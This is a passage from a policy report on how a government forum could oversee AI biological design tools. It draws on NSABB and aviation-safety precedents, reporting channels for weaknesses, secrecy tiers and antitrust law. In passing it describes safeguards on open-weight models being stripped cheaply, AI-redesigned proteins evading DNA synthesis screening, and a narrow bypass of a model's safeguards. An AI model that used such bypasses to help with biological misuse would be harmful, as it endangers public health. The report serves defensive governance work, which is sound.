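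*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 *Nature* article carried by *Scientific American*, covers the board's first seven years. In June 2005, NIH's director swore in 23 members with backgrounds in biology, medicine, law and national security. In 2007 they advised the government to develop guidelines and a code of conduct so scientists would report possible dangers at the start of a project. They also wanted a strategy for communicating sensitive results, including the option of restricted publication. Scientists resisted more paperwork, and the government largely ignored the advice.

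In October 2011 the board received two papers showing how H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. NIH had funded both studies after an expert panel named the question a research priority in 2006. Nobody had properly examined the studies for possible misuse before the work began, so the board had to decide what to do about results that already existed.

The board's members exchanged hundreds of emails, spent more than 24 hours on conference calls and reached a recommendation in under six weeks. On 21 November they advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended a restriction before. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) gives the board's reasons as bioterrorism and the risk of an accidental release. The health department announced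 in late December that it would follow the advice.

There was no system for deciding which scientists could see the data, checking who they were and sending them the material lawfully in many countries. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu researchers, recommended full publication. NIH then asked the NSABB to reconsider, and the board met on 29 and 30 March.

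The NIH director told the members that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Restricting the data could also damage an international agreement on sharing flu viruses. The board had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. The board's advice was not binding (NSABB, 2012), but the health secretary accepted it on 20 April.

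The board's change of mind was not in itself a failure. The researchers had explained the benefits more fully and had clarified that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets they infected, which some members had not understood. But David Relman, who voted against publishing the second paper, said he had seen no new data that made him less worried about it. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the presentations were one-sided, though the NIH official in charge of the board disagreed.

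It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to the evidence and how much to the lack of a workable alternative. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, and several others still thought that restricted access would have been best, and they could have voted for it if the government had built a system to manage access after the board's 2007 report. A forum on AI could meet the same problem with a biological design tool or a dataset. Advice to limit access is little use unless someone can already check the users and host the material securely, because developers who have finished a tool are unlikely to wait while officials work out how to do this.

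There was also a conflict of interest, because NIH had funded the research, ran the board, and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the possible effect on his own funding had crossed his mind, but said he voted his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute handled much of the money, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". He may well have been right, but members should not have to rely on a funder's goodwill. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* that federal agencies still took the lead in overseeing research they had paid for. Under the July 2026 policy, the funding agencies will also set up the new board that reviews risky experiments.

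During the March meeting, the government released a policy that required agencies to find and monitor risky projects they funded. The board had asked for early identification of such projects nearly five years before. The public dispute over H5N1 evidently did more to produce the policy than the board's report did.

### When officials control the calendar

The government continued to consult the board after 2012, but on questions that officials chose. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments expected to make flu viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous. The board's main contribution came in 2016, when it proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of such work that might need extra federal oversight, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials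 later asked the board to review the rules on dual-use research and consider how oversight could keep pace with science. The board reported in March 2023, and the government issued a new policy in 2024.

The board cannot begin such work by itself. Under its charter, published on NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves every agenda and can end a meeting in the public interest. The charter estimates staff support at 0.2 of a person-year, or one day a week. That might be enough to arrange meetings and circulate papers, but it is far too little to follow a fast-moving technology.

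The charter expects about three meetings a year. NIH's list shows 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024, an average of roughly one and a half, and they are unevenly spread:

| Gap between listed meetings | Length |
|---|---|
| November 2012 to October 2014 | 23 months |
| May 2017 to January 2020 | 32 months |
| January 2020 to February 2022 | 25 months |
| January 2023 to November 2024 | 22 months |

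The list omits the H5N1 meeting of March 2012, so the board may have met during some of these gaps, and working groups could also have been active. Even so, the pattern is poor for a body meant to keep up with biology. The third gap covered the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when arguments about laboratory safety were most intense. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that the government's views on research oversight were on the agenda when the board reconvened online.

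The NSABB's latest assignment was very close to the job of a forum on AI and biology. Officials asked it to study in silico research, biological design tools and the datasets used to build them, and to advise on testing models, checking customers, limiting access and publishing results safely. NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists Sarah Carter, lead author of NTI's 2023 proposal, as one of two chairs. So in January 2025 the United States had a group of outside experts working on much of what NTI had wanted governments to examine.

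NIH's page lists no report from the group. Under the charter, the full board must discuss a working group's advice before it goes to an official, and only the NIH employee can arrange that discussion. The last board meeting listed was on 21 November 2024. If the board has not met since then, the working group has had no formal way to deliver its advice.

The board's present status is uncertain. NIH's page lists only five voting members, out of a possible 25, and none of them works for an AI company. The charter on that page dates from April 2024 and would have expired after two years unless the department renewed it. Federal law requires the board, but that may not be enough to keep it active. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (April 2026) does not mention the NSABB, but it reports that the health department closed 77 advisory committees in 2025. It also reports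 that NIH failed to convene another board that Congress had required, although nobody had formally abolished it.

An advisory body in this position still has some influence. The H5N1 vote mattered because officials had publicly asked for advice on a decision they had to make, so ignoring it would have been awkward. Members can also speak for themselves, as Relman and Osterholm did. Some experts have gone further since 2025. After the Commerce Department closed a committee on the census, its members formed an independent version and published their own recommendations. A similar group on AI and biology could also publish advice, but it would have as little access as NTI's forum.

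Courts can sometimes help. In 2026 a court found that the Energy Department had broken the law by using a secret panel on climate science, and a judge temporarily blocked changes to the membership of a vaccine committee. Those disputes concerned secrecy and balance. A board that has a lawful membership but is never called to meet has a weaker case, and its members may not want to sue the department that appointed them.

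GAO benefits from a different position in government. It works for Congress, so the health department cannot cancel its investigations. Over the past decade, GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, and agencies had carried out all but nine by December 2025. This record is not directly comparable with the NSABB's, because GAO can recommend many small administrative changes that are easy to accept. Its larger proposals have fared worse, including one for a single body to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. Still, while the NSABB needs permission to meet, GAO can return to a neglected recommendation and report publicly that nothing has been done.

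### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The NSABB only gave advice, and it depended on others for information. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has much better evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the American airline industry set it up in the late 1990s after a series of deadly crashes. Its members include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, and government agencies. Its original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation by 80 per cent within ten years.

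CAST looks for causes shared by several accidents or near misses. Its members then estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove, agree on the best ones, and check whether they work. Much of its early work aimed to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. CAST cannot order an airline to adopt a remedy, but the FAA is a member and can write regulations, so companies are volunteering information and improvements that the FAA could, in some cases, require.

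The data come largely from ordinary flights. Airlines analyse recordings of how their aircraft were flown, and employees report mistakes that might otherwise remain unknown. A non-profit contractor pools information from many airlines and removes details that would identify a crew or a company. The FAA generally does not punish people for honest mistakes they report through these programmes, so a pilot can usually admit an error without losing a licence. Crimes and deliberate violations are not protected. Federal rules also restrict the public release of information that companies submit voluntarily, so an airline can share a problem without giving competitors material for their advertising.

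Biosafety specialists have long wanted a similar arrangement. *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by a biosafety professional with more than 30 years' experience, calls for a national system of anonymous incident reports modelled partly on aviation. Snyder and colleagues also favour treating most lapses as a chance to learn, with penalties for people who are reckless or refuse to cooperate.

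The FAA and CAST say that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. CAST probably helped to spread good remedies faster, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. The figure comes from the organisations that would get the credit, and it compares two periods without showing what would have happened without CAST. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft during those years, and the FAA made better ground-warning equipment compulsory.

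The figures also depend on the end date. Fatal airline crashes had become so rare that a single one could change the figures noticeably, and a crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. Shared data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that government data already contained more than 15,000 cases, over little more than three years, of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other around the same airport.

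### How far the aviation comparison goes

Aviation engineers can learn from near misses because these events are common and closely related to crashes. If many aircraft approach one runway too fast, engineers know what could go wrong and can see from later flights whether a new procedure helped. Fatal crashes are rare, but there are millions of flights a year, so even a small change in risk eventually becomes visible.

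A forum on AI and biology would have no such feedback from disasters. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent. If a forum halved that risk, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would rise from about 97.0 to 98.5 per cent. Ten quiet years would be likely whether the forum had been a great success or had done nothing, so it could never honestly publish a figure like the 83 per cent one.

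It would therefore have to count events closer to near misses, such as blocked requests, bypassed safeguards or suspicious DNA orders. These are less informative than near misses in aviation, because an aircraft that comes close to a mountain is in danger whatever the pilot intended, whereas the person who bypassed a safeguard may be an ordinary scientist, as Anthropic's report showed. The aviation method can still help to find weak safeguards, but not to count attackers.

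Deliberate attackers also adapt. Aviation can share its lessons widely because hazards such as ice on a wing don't change in response. But when an AI company explains how somebody defeated a safeguard, another person may copy the method or look for a way round the repair. A biosecurity forum would therefore have to limit some lessons to the companies that can fix the problem, and small developers might then miss the warnings they most need.

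The number of participants is another difficulty. A regulator can bring most large airlines into one room, and all of them need its permission to fly. Developers of biological AI tools are spread across dozens of countries, and many are university groups that need no licence. Those that release open tools may have no usage data to share. Airlines also have a reason to cooperate with competitors, because a crash damages confidence in all of them, but a small laboratory may not expect to suffer if somebody misuses another group's model.

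The comparison works better for a few large companies that run their models on their own computers. They have logs, security staff and a shared interest in avoiding a scandal, and they see the same kinds of attempted misuse. DNA suppliers are in a similar position, because when a customer splits an order among several of them, each sees only its own part. An aviation-style exchange among these companies could start with a common definition of a serious incident and a promise not to punish honest reports. It would cover very little of the open software that universities produce, so officials would still need to test those tools themselves.

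A reporting system may suit ordinary laboratory accidents even better. Spills, failed equipment and mistakes in procedure happen far more often than attacks, and the people involved usually want to prevent them. Reports could reveal that several institutions have the same faulty equipment before it causes an infection. The system would be worth having whether or not AI makes biology more dangerous, though a government would learn almost nothing from it about what the newest models can do.

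## How should a government forum be built?

Even with an aviation-style exchange among the large companies, a scientist elsewhere who found a problem would have no obvious person to report it to. A government that wants to fill that gap has to decide what its forum is for, who belongs to it, what members may see and what they can require of others. Each decision restricts the next. For example, a forum that stores dangerous findings has to exclude some people with useful opinions, and companies will report less to a forum that punishes them.

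### Watching capabilities or handling weaknesses

The forum could limit itself to monitoring AI capabilities. It would commission tests, compare the results with horizon scans and forecasts, and tell ministers what had changed since its last meeting. Most of this work could be public, since a forum that did nothing else would hold little secret information. Monitoring is needed because the evidence behind policy can be out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a Washington round table in June 2025 where one participant observed that research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used AI models from 2022.

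Or the forum could handle researchers' reports of safeguards that fail. Someone has to check each claim, tell the people who can fix the fault, and keep the details confidential until it is fixed. These reports arrive without warning, and a few specialists can handle them better than a large committee.

On 12 June 2026, in a dispute over cybersecurity, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 model and a safeguarded version, Fable 5. The company said the cause was only a narrow way around the safeguards, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the episode to a "pickup game" because the two sides made up the rules as they went. She expects a similar crisis in biology, where government and industry have no established way to share information about threats. She proposes a permanent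 AI Threat Fusion Center through which they would exchange classified threat information, starting with biology.

A forum should probably both review what AI tools can do and take in reports of weaknesses, because a reported weakness is also evidence of the tools' capabilities, and the same specialists are needed to interpret it. But urgent reports would keep pushing routine reviews off the agenda, and the secrecy appropriate for an unrepaired weakness would spread to work that should be public. The simplest way to guard against both problems is to give each job its own staff. A panel of outside members could review capabilities on a fixed schedule and a small response team of officials could handle reports of weaknesses, with one director running both.

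### Who should have a seat

The forum needs to include the large AI companies, since they know what their next models will do and can see how people use the current ones. Some already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the members do not include SpaceXAI or any start-up.

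Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need seats too. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a test of several such models. Their capabilities were close to those of the leading closed models, and her team found removing the safeguards cheap and fairly trivial. A forum that heard only from companies running models on their own computers would focus on filters and usage logs, which do not exist for a downloaded copy.

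Academics who make biological design tools are most often missing. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more than drug companies' proprietary ones, which already have limited access. These academics will also matter more as AI agents improve. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several biological tools through a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation, and the company that makes an agent may not know what each tool can do. The tool makers may also be unaware that agents are using their work.

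An invitation alone will not bring in academic tool developers. A large company can send policy staff, but a professor who spends four weeks a year on the forum has that much less time for research. The government should pay for that time, rotate the seats among laboratories and let tool developers nominate their own representatives. It could also offer developers a useful service, such as a confidential safety test before they release a new version.

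DNA suppliers see when a design starts to become a physical object. The larger ones are easy to find. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, for example, signed NTI's statement on AI and biology. Smaller suppliers also matter, because a customer refused by a large company can try them next. Biosecurity specialists can say which findings deserve attention. Public-health experts would have to deal with an outbreak, but they also depend on research that restrictions could slow, so they have reason to object to both carelessness and excessive caution.

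Intelligence officials are harder to place. They may know whether any group is actually trying to do what a test suggests is possible, and Hersman argues that companies need this knowledge to design sensible safeguards. But some academics, particularly those with foreign colleagues and students, would hesitate to speak freely in front of them. It would be better for the officials to work with the response team and brief the panel when they have relevant information.

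### Secrets and clearances

Security clearances take a long time to get, and only US citizens can get the ones Hersman has in mind, which rules out many people who work at AI companies. She suggests a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others when a case requires it. Officials would also write reports with "tear lines", so they could detach the less sensitive part and share it more widely. A company might then learn which behaviour to look for without learning how an intelligence agency discovered it.

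Companies also have secrets to protect. Under Hersman's plan, they would share suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and outputs, and findings about their models' capabilities, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. This limit is sensible, but only a legal guarantee would make it credible. NIH's limited ability to protect commercial information discouraged companies from cooperating with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and AI companies have at least as much to lose.

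Export controls restrict the transfer of information that could help someone make weapons, so a company that shares a worrying test result could face civil or criminal penalties. Its lawyers may well decide that saying nothing is safer. Hersman thinks that a formal body with clear rules on who may receive such findings would help, but that Congress may also have to change the law.

### Would the forum's own files be dangerous?

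A forum that collects weaknesses in safeguards will hold information that attackers want. One stolen password or dishonest employee could expose faults that many researchers had found separately over several years. The forum should therefore start by collecting less. Staff often need to know that a safeguard fails and how to repair it, but don't need to keep complete instructions for defeating it.

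For material that it does have to keep, the forum can use compartments and tiers. Compartments divide the files by case, so that people see only the cases they work on. Suppose thirty staff handle forty open cases. If everyone can read everything, one stolen password exposes all forty, but if each person has access to four cases, it exposes four. Tiers divide the material by how dangerous it is:

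| Material | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| General findings and yearly statistics | The public |
| The type of tool affected and the progress of repairs | Panel members who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| The technical report on one weakness | Staff and reviewers on that case, and whoever can fix it |
| Intelligence about particular people or groups | Cleared officials and a few cleared company employees |

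This follows a suggestion from the Washington round table, where several participants wanted public findings for democratic accountability and protected channels for sensitive details. Guerra points to human genome data as a precedent for this kind of access. Managed-access rules let legitimate researchers use the data without all of it being posted online.

Compartments can also keep two teams from realizing that they are looking at parts of the same problem. A few senior staff should therefore have an index of all the cases, with short descriptions and no technical detail. The forum also needs written rules for deciding what to release. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues offer a framework and toolkit for such decisions in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*.

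### The screening weakness of 2023 to 2025

A team led by Microsoft handled a dangerous finding with care. It found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some synthesis screening software did not reliably recognise them.

The project began when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for an October 2023 workshop at the University of Washington. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they tested the idea with four DNA synthesis companies. At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who held up their paper and said they probably did not want to distribute it. They got this good advice from the government only because McKelvey happened to attend.

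Microsoft describes what followed as a "cybersecurity-style response". In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell those who can repair it before they tell the public. Here, Microsoft worked with specialists in screening and DNA synthesis, including Diggans of Twist Bioscience. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that developers wrote and deployed updates for the screening software while the project was still running.

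*The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's personal website, dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The full findings could therefore have stayed confidential for just over 23 months, although the team may have disclosed parts earlier.

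After the updates, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to keep their original function, so about 3 in 100 still got through. That is not an estimate of how many dangerous orders would succeed, because the team judged function by computer and some of the proteins that got through might not work. The figure also does not cover suppliers that have not installed the updates or do not screen at all. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has seen before is a harder problem.

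The team placed its sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, instead of posting them online. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and sign an agreement if IBBIS approves. IBBIS can also release material later if it is no longer dangerous. *Science* accepted this arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to share their data openly.

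The case is encouraging, but it was easy in several respects. The discoverers worked for a very large company and had no trouble getting attention. Only a few organisations had to make the repair, and they wanted to. A doctoral student who found a fault in a popular open tool would have fewer contacts, and nobody could update the copies that people had already downloaded. No public authority was in charge in 2023, so the outcome depended largely on the judgement of the people involved.

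### Warning signs that several companies share

A forum may also need to notice a danger that no single researcher or company has discovered. RAND (2026) argues this in a strategy published on 18 August, which sets out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Two of them concern detection: monitoring AI model use in real time, and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

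Someone planning an attack might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different sellers. Each of these signs looks ambiguous alone, but together they can form a recognisable pattern, according to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND report. RAND concludes that somebody has to build a central system for sharing these signs, because no single organisation can see enough of them.

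A hypothetical example shows the promise of this idea and its main difficulty. Suppose an AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller share a million customers, ten of whom intend harm. Each company's alarm catches half of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. A company acting alone would get about five real alarms and 10,000 false ones. If the three compare their lists and keep only the people who appear on all of them, they will find on average 1.25 of the ten and one innocent person. Someone on all three lists is more likely than not to be dangerous, but the companies will miss most of the ten.

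The calculation assumes that innocent people set off the three alarms independently, but in practice they wouldn't, because virologists ask AI models about viruses, order viral DNA and buy equipment to grow viruses. If the million customers include 1,000 such scientists, each with a 50% chance of setting off each alarm, about 125 of them will be on all three lists, and only around one name in a hundred will be a real threat. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar problem with BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological agents in cities. Natural microbes often triggered false alarms, which damaged trust in the system.

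Pooling would therefore work best alongside a register of vetted scientists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. With a register, reviewers would clear most of the 125 quickly, but it would also help a vetted scientist who meant harm. Being listed should therefore lower a person's priority for review, but not remove the alarm.

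To compare lists, companies also have to recognise when they have flagged the same customer, which is difficult if they may not share identifiable user logs. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that workshop participants called for "privacy-preserving" ways to share information. Each company could convert the account details of flagged customers into codes by a common method and send only the codes. If two codes matched, officials could seek the customer's name through the normal legal process. This would miss a careful attacker who used different identities, but it could identify the many people who don't take that precaution.

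### Antitrust law

RAND's summary says the strategy will need "legal clarification" but gives no details. The best-documented obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that reduce competition. Sharing information about a suspicious customer is unlikely to fix prices, but company lawyers can't always predict what a court would allow. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about a related problem, in which foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. He said the forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect this and had not discussed how to stop it.

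Companies now have less official reassurance that sharing information with competitors won't break antitrust law. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew general guidelines on collaboration among competitors that had been in place since 2000. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity was more helpful because it said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about threats. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the statement did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices. The statement also could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law.

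Congress solved much of that problem for cybersecurity with a 2015 law that expressly permits such sharing. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that a draft bill released in June 2026 would renew it. But the 2015 law covers traditional cybersecurity, not AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

A separate bill from 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would cover such models. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or agree to delay a release in order to reduce the risk. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address the risk, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The Just Security article describes abuse of these protections as highly unlikely, but its writers developed an earlier proposal on the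 subject, and their institute advised the bill's sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

New agency guidance would be quicker. Lawfare suggests the agencies could promise to judge safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Just Security questions this approach because courts applying that rule have given little weight to public safety. Guidance would still be useful while Congress considers the bill, since the immediate problem is lawyers' caution rather than actual lawsuits.

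A government forum can be designed to avoid part of the difficulty. Hersman suggests that companies send anonymised data to the central body, which would combine it, so competitors never exchange data directly. The body would then tell an AI company that one of its accounts needed attention without revealing a rival's customer list.

### Open meetings and balanced membership

American officials who want outside advice must also consider the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies to most groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, unless every member is a regular federal employee. Such a committee needs a charter, and the agency must announce its meetings, which are normally open to the public. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and neither the appointing agency nor any special interest may improperly influence its advice.

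These rules may help explain why so many American bodies consist only of officials. The White House group on AI and biology promised in July 2026 can avoid the Act as long as it has no outside members. If OSTP invited developers and biosecurity specialists to join and give advice as a group, the Act would probably apply.

An agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but it must give its reasons in writing. A dangerous finding by a university scientist might be neither classified nor commercial, so it would fit these exceptions badly. Officials could perhaps classify the finding, but then many of the people who need to fix the fault it describes would not be allowed to read it. Congress could address this with a narrow exception for unclassified findings that would help someone cause mass harm.

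Separating the panel from the response team would help even without a new law. The panel would have a charter under the Act and hold public meetings on capabilities. The response team would consist of regular federal employees, who can consult outside experts individually because the Act covers only advice from groups. Avoiding the Act altogether would be a mistake, because its balance requirement gives academics and public-health experts an argument for seats on a panel that large companies might otherwise dominate. Open meetings also let outsiders see whether the panel is still active.

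### What the forum can make others do

A purely advisory forum is the easiest kind to create. It needs little or no legislation, and companies may speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. But officials can ignore its recommendations, as they largely did with the NSABB's 2007 proposals on risky research.

One remedy is to require the government to respond to the forum's advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, can't order anyone to follow its safety recommendations. But when it sends one to the transport secretary, the law requires a written reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. A similar rule would suit a forum on AI and biology. Ministers could still reject bad advice, and the public would know they had done so. If the advice was too sensitive to publish, the reply could go to a legislative committee.

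The right to a reply is little use if the forum doesn't know what is happening. Companies can withhold information from a voluntary body, and the company with the most worrying result may have the strongest reason to do so. Several American proposals would therefore require disclosure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says that the June draft would oblige large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

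The draft's sponsors have since split it into separate bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. It also goes well beyond gathering information. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's main sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

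Hersman prefers to keep enforcement separate from information sharing. She wants firewalls that stop officials from using shared data to punish a company, and legal protection for companies that take part in good faith. Without such protection, employees may stop writing down their concerns or send everything through lawyers. But a company should not be able to escape responsibility for serious misconduct by reporting it to the forum first. Aviation's rule, which protects only honest mistakes, is a reasonable compromise.

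The forum should have the right to a reply, and a separate agency should have a narrow power to demand information. The agency could require companies to report serious incidents, test results and the number of conversations their filters flagged, and the forum could ask it to use that power. The power would help very little with open design tools, which the government would still have to test.

### Could companies capture the forum?

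Regulatory capture happens when a public body starts to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. This could happen to the forum even without bribery. AI companies would know more than anyone else about the newest models, could pay far more than the government and might later employ the forum's staff. Members who depended on the companies for data would also have a reason not to offend them.

Company influence on a forum could be hard to see. Large companies would benefit if a forum decided that open academic tools were the main danger, since restrictions on those tools would affect them little and might hurt competitors. Guerra's concern about open tools may be right, and she doesn't work for an AI company. But if a panel full of company representatives reached the same conclusion, nobody could be sure whether they did so because of the evidence or their companies' interests.

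Some of Hersman's suggestions would increase the danger. She wants companies and government to run her centre jointly and share its staff and some of its costs, because government salaries are low and companies will not trust a body in which they have no say. This arrangement may be acceptable for a centre that exchanges information about outside threats, but a forum that also assesses the companies' own models needs more distance from them.

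Excluding current developers altogether, as the EU does from its scientific panel, loses much of their knowledge. A middle course is to let company members explain and argue but not vote on findings about any company's model. The other protections are familiar ones:

- Public money should pay for the forum, and it should have enough technical staff to check what companies tell it.
- No single industry should have a majority on the panel, and the chair should have no financial ties to AI companies.
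- Staff should wait a fixed period before they join a company whose products they have assessed.
- Members who disagree with a finding should be able to publish their reasons, with any dangerous details removed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that review AI companies. But if companies could choose and pay their reviewers, even independent reviewers might be lenient to avoid losing customers. Letting the government assign reviewers would reduce this pressure.

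### One report from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows how the parts could work together. A researcher at a public university uses a free biological design tool and notices that the latest version has regained an ability that its developers had deliberately left out. She isn't sure whether this is dangerous and doesn't know the developers.

She fills in a form on the forum's website. It asks what kind of tool is involved, what she thinks it can do and who else knows, and tells her not to include outputs or instructions. An intake officer, a government scientist, decides who may open the file and limits access to three people. He replies the same day, asks her not to run further tests, and promises that the forum will not treat an honest report as misconduct.

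A biologist and a software engineer from the response team triage the case within two working days. To decide whether it is urgent, they consider whether the ability would help an attacker, how many people have the tool, whether the problem is already public and whether anybody can fix it. People have downloaded the new version 3,000 times, and AI agents can operate it. The engineer rates the case urgent but the biologist does not, so under the forum's rules the higher rating stands until the experts have looked at the case.

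The head of the response team chooses three outside reviewers and consults them separately. One understands this type of model, another knows the biology, and the third works on synthesis screening. She rejects a fourth candidate because his company sells a competing tool. The reviewers run the software on an isolated computer and test it with a harmless substitute. After ten days, two of them conclude that the problem is real but smaller than the researcher feared. The third thinks the outputs are too unreliable to matter. The head of the team decides to treat the weakness as confirmed and records the disagreement.

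After a lawyer has checked the export-control and antitrust rules, the forum's director decides whom to notify. The developers receive the full report and take three weeks to release a corrected version. Two AI companies learn enough to stop their agents from using the old version in this way. DNA suppliers get an update for their screening software, but no explanation of how to produce the designs it detects. The forum's contacts in other governments receive a one-paragraph warning. Nobody can recall the 3,000 copies, so the director keeps the case open until all the suppliers have installed the update, which takes the slowest one six weeks.

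The researcher wants to publish, and the forum has no power to stop her. She and the director agree that she will wait until 60 days after her report. Her paper then describes the problem and the repair in general terms, while an independent organisation holds the code and outputs under managed access. The director consults two panel members with no ties to the companies involved about what the forum itself should publish, then approves a short notice that names the tool, credits the researcher and mentions the third reviewer's doubts.

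At its next meeting, the panel recommends that public research funders pay for a safety check before each major release of such tools. The science minister has 90 days to answer. On day 88 she rejects the proposal because of the cost and publishes her estimate, which the panel thinks is about double the actual cost.

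## What does adaptive governance require?

Even a well-designed forum can only recommend that a rule change. Changing it takes time, and the tools may advance before the new rule is ready. Adaptive governance tries to shorten this delay by settling in advance how officials will test, monitor and revise a rule. NTI asked governments for something similar in 2023, but the idea is much older than today's AI, and most of the experience with it comes from fields such as fisheries management and air pollution control.

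### Where the idea comes from

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described what scholars now call the dilemma of control. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their work. Biological design tools fit this description well. When a university group releases one, nobody can be sure what people will do with it, and if it turns out to be dangerous a year later, thousands of people may have copies.

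Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. His main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it with little difficulty. By that standard, a developer worried about a new tool should start with managed access, because she can open the tool to everyone later but cannot recall an open release. A ban is harder to correct than it looks, since a research team that has broken up may not re-form when the ban ends.

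In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) used the term "adaptive governance" for managing shared resources such as fish stocks and forests. They argue that a rule that cannot change will probably fail, because whoever wrote it trusted the science of the day too much. One of their examples is the cod fishery off eastern Canada, where the government allowed generous catches in the 1980s because scientists' estimates, based mainly on offshore data, suggested that stocks were recovering. Inshore fishers were catching ever smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but officials ignored them, and the fishery later collapsed. In biology, a DNA supplier or a small academic group might likewise notice a change before any official test detects it.

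Dietz and colleagues also say this kind of governance is easier when people can monitor the resource cheaply, technology changes at a moderate pace, and the group can keep outsiders away. AI in biology meets none of these conditions well, so a government can't simply copy what worked for Maine's lobster fishery, one of the successes they describe.

### Planned revision and ad hoc reaction

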